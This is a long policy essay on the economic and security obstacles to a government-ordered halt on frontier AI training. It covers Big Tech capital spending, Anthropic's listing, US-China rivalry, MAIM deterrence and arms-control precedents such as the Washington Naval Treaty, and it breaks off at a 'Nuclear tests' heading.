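Even if a government could find every chip, it would still have to be willing to stop companies from using them to train better models. The economic version of the lock-in claim is that no government will order a halt because AI spending gives so many people so much to lose. Recent financial data support this claim for the near future, but the obstacle may not keep growing, because the spending increasingly relies on outside investors, some of whom are losing patience.

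### How much money is involved

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI companies rent. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on fixed assets, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their spending higher, at over $515 billion. The companies will have to fund further increases largely from reserves, new shares or debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects borrowing to rise again in 2027.

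Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Before the listing, some investors cut their valuation of the company by about a quarter within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives updated figures from Anthropic's amended filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year.

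The annual figures are more reliable than the interim ones, because US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited but not the interim accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states on its cover that no regulator has confirmed its accuracy.

| Measure | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Company-stated, added up by Fitzgerald |
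| Their planned capital spending for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, added up by Fitzgerald |
| AI bonds issued by the largest cloud companies in 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England estimate, in Morningstar |
| Those companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England estimate, in Morningstar |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audited; in Hindustan Times |
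| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company-stated, in The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, mainly computing | $895.4 billion | Company-stated, in The Tech Portal |
| Money raised by Anthropic's share offering | $81.3 billion | Press report of a completed sale, in The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic's value before listing | About $1.5 trillion | Unnamed investors, in Khaleej Times |

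### Is the economy too dependent on AI spending?

According to The Edge Singapore, the Bank of England estimated in late 2025 that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth in the first half of that year, and that AI had driven two thirds of the year's gains in the S&P 500 share index. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "We can't afford to go backwards," citing a similar figure for growth and warning that a reversal would risk a recession.

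Economists dispute how much the economy would lose. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. But he thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the loss. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero", because the United States imports so much of the equipment.

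Whoever is right about the size of the contribution, Sacks's argument also has the problem that investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent the same amount next year as this year, their contribution to growth would fall to zero even without a halt. The US economy will therefore lose this boost at some point, though a sudden halt would make the adjustment much more abrupt.

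### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology can become locked in even if a better one exists. In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose that people who prefer technology B value it at 10 points more than technology A, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. Once A is more than ten adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. To win anyone over, a subsidy for B has to exceed 20 points when A is 30 adopters ahead, and 90 points when A is 100 ahead.

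The obstacle in Arthur's model does grow without limit, and parts of the AI industry resemble it. More customers bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and better models, and businesses build their software around the models they already use. But Arthur's adopters each choose separately and nobody can choose for all of them, whereas a government can. His model explains why a market won't leave AI by itself, but it doesn't show that a law couldn't stop companies from training the next model.

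The returns also have to keep increasing. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) at minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The spending could pay off later, but an industry can't keep expanding on those terms unless someone keeps funding it.

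### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is close to the fourth part of the lock-in claim, that the option to halt disappears before AI does visible harm. Collingridge's claim is weaker because it leaves late control possible. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse.

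Some of Anthropic's contracts for computing power are easier to leave than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that either side can cancel a deal with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. According to the same article, Anthropic can leave its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that $441 billion of a $630 billion group of contracts, or 70%, is non-cancellable.

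A contract clause suspending payments if governments ordered a halt would make the decision to sign easier to reverse. It would also move the loss to the suppliers, who would presumably charge for the risk, but at least somebody would then have to put a price on a halt in advance. Companies are still signing contracts that could include such a clause.

### Who would lose, and what they can do about it

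People who would each lose a lot from a policy usually lobby harder than people who would each gain a little. The companies that would lose from a halt are also unusually well connected, because they own stakes in, supply and lend to one another. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Both also sell it computing power. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which means many voters will have a stake too.

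The industry has also begun spending directly on politics. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both figures come from the organisations themselves and predate most of the 2026 election campaign, so they are minimums. The four big data-centre builders together spend about $100 million on capital projects every hour, so the industry could afford to spend far more on politics if it felt threatened.

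The donations also show that the industry does not lobby as one. A company's shareholders can't necessarily force it to race. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a special share, and on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But founder control offers little protection against pressure from rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace development alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research.

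Jobs are a weaker obstacle than money, since the leading AI companies employ only a few thousand technical staff. Many more people build data centres or make chips, but plenty of other workers fear that AI will replace them and might welcome a halt. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and offered voluntary redundancy schemes covering about 60,000 employees to trim its budget, according to Finance.ua.

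### Stopping training is not the same as switching off AI

Many businesses already depend on AI services. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. That is a small amount for such large companies, and Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Still, suddenly losing the service would be disruptive, and spending is growing fast. If dependence keeps growing, it could lead to the soft point of no return, when people no longer want to switch the systems off.

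A halt on training would leave those services running. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of how different the two costs are:

| | Switching off deployed models | Halting new frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Loses all $16.3 billion | Loses nothing at first |
| **Computing** | Frees all $8.95 billion worth | Frees part of an estimated $5.9 billion worth |
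| **Customers** | Lose the service | Keep the existing models |
| **Fixed contracts** | Anthropic owes the money for idle chips | Anthropic owes the money but can use the chips to serve customers |

The $5.9 billion, a Tom's Hardware estimate, includes smaller experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so a halt on frontier training would free only some of it. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing capacity, so it could probably sell at least some of the capacity a halt freed.

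AI models age quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* quotes Anthropic as saying that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. This would seriously hurt a company that stopped alone, because customers would move to rivals with newer models. In a collective halt, rivals would have no newer models to offer, so existing ones would keep their customers for longer.

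If frontier development stopped, though, prices would probably fall as other companies caught up with the leaders. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens (the small units of text that models process), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If models nearly as good as the leaders' sold for close to the lower price, the leaders' revenue could shrink even if people used AI as much as before.

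The largest cost of a halt would be the growth that investors have already paid for. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would earn about $68 billion a year, roughly the same as the $69.8 billion it owes in the next 12 months. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, about $35 billion more than its revenue, before it pays its staff. Its cash in September plus what it raised in November comes to about $237 billion, so it could survive a halt for some time, but it couldn't meet all its commitments indefinitely without more growth or better terms.

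If two thirds of the four big companies' capital spending depends on training (the share of Anthropic's computing that goes to training), a halt would threaten about $480 billion of spending a year, or around 1.5% of US output. This is a crude upper limit, and the real figure should be much lower, because these companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud services, advertising and running existing models, and they import much of the equipment. The fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction, but nobody can estimate that damage well in advance.

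### Existing limits on the boom

Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 US data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. The newspaper also cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building more. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a blocked one can move to another town, so the permanent loss may be much smaller than $130 billion. But the opposition shows that the industry, despite its money, doesn't reliably win even local political fights. Supply also limits spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

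Finance is becoming more expensive too. Lenders charge companies linked to AI about 1.15 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 0.78 for similarly rated companies in general. After the third-quarter results, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in a day, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall largely to investors' doubts about AI spending. Neither problem has stopped the boom so far. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

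### Two valuable products that governments stopped

CFCs were cheap, seemed safe, and were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the science for years and argued that restrictions would be very expensive. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production later recovered as other uses grew.

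In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in rich countries by 1998. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then strengthened the treaty so that rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. People could keep using the refrigerators they had.

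The deal to phase out CFCs was easier to accept because it left existing products in use. A halt to frontier AI development would likewise be easier to accept if it allowed current models. However, DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, which were a small part of its business. A company like Anthropic could keep selling its current models, but it has nothing comparable to sell in place of better ones.

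German nuclear power is a better test of whether a government will give up something valuable. Reactors supplied about 22% of the country's electricity in 2010, and late that year Angela Merkel's government extended their working lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors offline within days. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

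The utilities sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The closures also led Germany to burn more coal, so the decision may well have been a mistake. Still, the case shows that large sunk costs and a recent political victory can fail to protect an industry once the public mood changes. However, Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and it could act alone because it didn't fear that a rival that kept its reactors would overpower it. The case is good evidence against a purely economic lock-in, but not evidence of whether governments would stop an industry they consider vital to their security.

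### What a crash would change

A financial crash could remove much of the economic obstacle to stopping without anyone deciding to stop. Companies would cancel projects, the industry would have less money to spend on politics, and investors who had already taken their losses would have less to fear from a ban on new training. According to Vedomosti's *Экономисты ЕЦБ предупредили о рисках для финансовых рынков из-за ИИ* (2026), economists at the European Central Bank see AI companies' growing reliance on debt as a similarity to the dotcom bubble.

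In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although prices partly recovered. The Bank of England reported little effect on wider markets, but warned that a more severe shock could spread, including to government debt. Anthropic completed its record share sale that same week, and its shares rose 34% on their first day, so investors can evidently be frightened about AI in general and still be eager to fund a leading developer.

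A crash might also make a halt harder. A government facing a recession could rescue the industry, as many rescued their banks in 2008, and then own part of what it would need to shut down. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply, perhaps to buyers that inspectors would struggle to trace. The dotcom crash did not stop the internet, because the cables were already in the ground and people still wanted to use them.

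The economic obstacle to stopping will probably keep growing for as long as investors fund the boom, but it could shrink quickly afterwards. Lenders can write off debts and companies can renegotiate contracts, whereas the discovery of cheaper training methods can't be undone. The risk for anyone who wants a halt is that a dangerous model arrives while the economic obstacle is near its peak.

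## How governments came to treat frontier AI as a security matter

Investors may stop funding frontier AI if it doesn't pay, but a government that thinks its security depends on the technology could fund it at a loss. The United States and China both describe AI as strategically vital, and American officials regularly give the rivalry as a reason not to slow down. Treating AI as a security matter makes a halt harder to agree on, and it also leads governments to tighten their control over the chips and companies that a halt would have to restrict.

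### What the official documents call for

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a development plan that described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. It aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to bring civilian and military research closer together. Most of the plan concerned industry and public services, and it also called for laws to keep AI safe and controllable.

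On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and watch its citizens. The government was therefore already treating AI hardware as a security matter almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the controls three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A government with that aim has a reason to resist a halt even if it trusts its rival to comply, because a halt would stop its lead from growing.

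In October 2024, President Biden extended this approach from chips to models in a National Security Memorandum. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI, and the government to help protect AI companies from foreign spies. The memorandum, part of which is classified, also made the US AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary safety testing.

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term government contracts for AI and cloud companies. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence of a similar Chinese project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the programme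 is meant to speed up science with AI, and it has no mandate to build AGI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and its first sentence describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It recommends faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. It also recommends research into controlling AI systems and government tests of frontier models for security risks, so the administration regarded racing and caution as compatible.

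Trump's own statements in 2026 leave less room for caution. In September he argued that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle SI" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. He later told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That remark suggests that money matters to him as well as security.

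Chinese leaders seldom talk publicly about winning an AI race. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology, asked for self-reliance in chips and software, and warned of unprecedented risks. That August, the State Council set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

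The Foreign Ministry presents China as the country that wants open cooperation. When a journalist asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, a spokeswoman replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles (Sina News, *外交部*, 2026). The next day, 17 November, a spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to justify its chip controls, which he called "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. These replies are written for foreigners and commit China to nothing. The adoption targets are better evidence of its priorities because officials have to meet them, though the targets wouldn't reveal a secret programme if there were one.

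### Why the leader resists more than the follower

Unlike a business deal, a security deal that leaves you better off may still be a bad one if it helps your rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the deal's value to a state, V is what the state gets, W is what its rival gets, and k is how much the state cares about the gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that a race would leave the leader with 6 and the follower with 2, because both run a risk of catastrophe, and that a halt would leave each with 8:

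| How much the gap matters (k) | Leader: race | Leader: halt | Follower: race | Follower: halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **0.5** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **1** | 10 | 8 | −2 | 8 |

When k is above 0.5, the leader prefers to race even though a halt would make it better off in absolute terms. The more the follower cares about the gap, the more strongly it prefers a halt. This fits what the two governments have been saying, though China could also be calling for common rules because doing so takes little effort and might slow the Americans down.

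As in the two-by-two games, a halt becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. If racing would leave the two sides with 2 and −2, the leader prefers it only when k is above 1.5. The leader would also be more willing to halt if it could keep part of its advantage (9 against 7, say). Governments that treat AI as a security matter could therefore still reach a deal, but the deal may have to favour the leader, and China would probably find that hard to sign.

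The gap also matters less if nobody can use it to attack. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when states can use force with little loss to themselves. Amodei applies a similar test to AI. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement with China needs either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give the cheater an existential military advantage.

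### Secrets, inspectors and military customers

Security programmes tend to become secret, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn of accidents and for rivals to know how far a programme had got. So far this has mostly not happened. The leading American models are commercial products, and their developers have published reports of several serious incidents. A government project of the kind the commission wanted would probably publish much less.

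Inspection is a more immediate difficulty. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese inspectors examine the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Under the 2024 memorandum, a Chinese official who tried to see an American company's training code would be a counterintelligence target. Counting chips and checking cables would reveal far less, so the first inspections rivals accept will probably be of that kind.

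Armed forces have also become customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Frudd reports that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies.

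Under a halt, these users could keep their existing models, but they would worry about an enemy secretly getting better ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the administration's China policy, says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times). This is a reasonable argument against the United States stopping alone, but it is weaker against a joint halt, which would also stop new Chinese models. Hackers could still use the open-weight models already released.

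### The case that governments could stop what they control

A government that treats AI as a strategic asset acquires ways to restrain it. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on exporting AI chips and on Chinese companies renting them in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Officials who can decide which foreign companies may rent chips have some of the powers they would need to enforce a halt to frontier AI development.

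To catch smugglers, the AI Action Plan also recommends exploring chips that report their location. The same chips would help verify a halt. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House figure that Kumari cites, and Trump wants to increase that share. In KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he says he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more of the world's chips would be within reach of one government.

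China's government also controls AI tightly. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessments are largely about political content, but they show that the government is willing to delay a commercial product it considers risky.

However, the chip controls push China to stop relying on foreign suppliers. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, because they are trying to build their own. Global Times reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the licensed chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking. If it catches up, Washington will no longer be able to slow Chinese training by cutting off chip supplies, and a halt will depend entirely on Beijing's consent.

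Governments might want to use these powers because rulers don't want to lose control either. Xi said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control". Even Trump, discussing his preferred name for AI, said in November that the "problem is, it may be too super". A ruler who has spent decades removing rivals has reason to fear a machine that could outwit him. But he could also conclude that he needs to build a powerful AI first and keep it under his control, so this fear could lead to either a halt or a race.

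Not everyone in government accepts the security argument for racing. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying it couldn't wait until 2027.

### Could the threat of sabotage enforce restraint?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the same, and argue that if every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine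 of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the project, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. To keep this from turning into a general war, the three authors recommend making the stages clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on in them. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because it would be impossible to hide.

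The threat works only if the rival notices the project in time, is willing to attack it and succeeds. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 10 to a country and halting is worth nothing. If sabotage leaves the country with a loss of 20, racing stops being worthwhile only when the chance of sabotage is above one in three. If the rival's three steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of about 69% for sabotage to be that likely. At 50% each, the chance of sabotage is only one in eight, and the country still races.

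Critics doubt that the chances of successful sabotage are high enough for deterrence to work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes that the launch and effects of nuclear weapons are unmistakable, whereas a state might not know how close its rival was to superintelligence, or whether an attack had done lasting damage. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it may be too late to react once AI is rapidly improving itself, so states would need to draw the line at an earlier and more visible point. Hendrycks has since defended deterrence as the best option available.

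Another problem is that the same data centres train new models and serve existing customers, so a country that bombed one would also be attacking its rival's hospitals, banks or whoever else relied on the service. That makes the threat less believable and more dangerous to carry out. Even a successful attack would only delay the project, so the attacker would have to be ready to repeat it.

Even if MAIM worked as intended, it would not halt AI development. It is meant to stop one state from seizing dominance, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to remain competitive in the meantime. Two rivals advancing at about the same pace might never trigger it. MAIM could still help sustain a halt, since a country considering breaking it would have to fear sabotage as well as the other side restarting its programme.

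### Is the race partly a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, questions the premise that all these arguments share. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that China has concentrated on applying AI throughout its economy. Americans who want less regulation or more government support still have a reason to talk of a race. Such talk can start a real one, because each government takes the other's preparations as proof that a race is under way. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing.

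The 2025 adoption targets and the commission's failure to find much evidence of a Chinese crash programme both support his account of China's priorities. But Chinese companies' goals differ from the state's. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek has aimed at AGI from the start. A state can end up in a race because its companies are racing, even if it did not plan to join one.

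The chip controls look like the clearest case of talk about a race helping to create one. The United States cut off China's access to advanced chips partly because it feared a Chinese military lead. China responded by working harder to make its own, which gave the United States more reason to worry. But China was already spending heavily on chipmaking before the 2022 controls, so American policy can explain only part of that effort.

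If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, some of the pressure to race comes from beliefs that leaders could correct, and a credible signal that the other side isn't racing might help more than an elaborate treaty. But his argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and both countries have built chip policies and military programmes around the rivalry, which would outlast a change of rhetoric.

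### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports another round, which she calls their first AI dialogue, just before Xi visited the White House in September 2026. These are the results since then:

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Where it comes from |
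|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written statements by both governments |
| 25–26 September | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| 10 November | An expected exchange of methods for testing models before release | A speech by Bessent |
| 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI | A television interview with Bessent the next day |
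| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | A press conference by Trump |

The September statements match almost word for word. The White House set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said that it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what form the warnings would take.

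In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment in command. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear how much of this the governments have done.

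Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and mentioned no specific military limits. The article also notes that Xi and Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers more operations than the 2024 agreement, but does not define a major action or specify whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

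Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. According to KJZZ, he gave no details about what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

None of these outcomes limits the development of frontier AI, and neither does the voluntary accord that American companies signed with the White House in September. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition. Kumari sets out Amodei's scale of possible agreements, from easy to hard. The two governments are somewhere near the easy end, which includes bans on particular dangerous uses and tests for acute risks. Limits on how fast AI may improve itself are further along the scale, and Amodei thinks a broad slowdown would be much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

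The incident channel, meant for reporting accidents, could still be useful for a halt. If both sides agreed, they could also use it to send the early warnings of large training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss it in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

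## Arms races that were stopped or capped

The United States and China have not agreed to limit frontier AI, but hostile governments have several times stopped or capped an arms race that was well under way. These cases show that rivals can stop after they have started racing, but they are weaker evidence that rivals could stop an AI race, because most of them capped the numbers of a familiar weapon that hardly anyone outside the armed forces wanted.

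| Agreement | How far the race had gone | What it limited | How the parties checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Dozens of battleships built or under construction | Tonnage and size of battleships | Spies and newspapers | Until the end of 1936 |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Three countries had tested hydrogen bombs | All nuclear tests | Remote sensors | 34 months |
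| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The same three had resumed testing | Tests anywhere except underground | Remote sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | More than 1,000 land-based long-range missiles each | Missile launchers | Satellites | Five years, then informally |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | First missile defences in place or under construction | Missile defences | Satellites | Until 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Several countries had developed such weapons | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force |
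| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 2,700 missiles built | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | Until 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | More than 10,000 long-range warheads each | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites and inspectors | 1994–2009 |

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building bigger battleships to keep up with one another. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop for ten years. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he wanted the three countries to scrap every capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) under construction and keep their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. He listed 66 ships to scrap, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) puts this at over half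 of the three navies' capital-ship tonnage, built or being built.

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in February 1922 that kept most of this plan. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. The U.S. Navy gives figures of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* estimates that the limits required the five countries to scrap more than 1.6 million tons.

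Japan's navy had calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. Japan accepted 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the region, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty would shrink an American fleet that Japan could not afford to match, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew how far Tokyo would go.

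The treaty had no inspectors, but spies and journalists could count battleships because they took years to build, usually in the open. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns.

The limits held for more than a decade, until Japan left. Navies competed in cruisers instead, and the London treaty of 1930 then capped those too. The United States and Japan also converted some of their unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The 1922 treaty limited carrier tonnage as well, but nobody knew then that carriers would matter more than battleships in the next war. A cap on the size of AI training runs would likewise give developers a reason to put more effort into algorithms.

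### Nuclear tests

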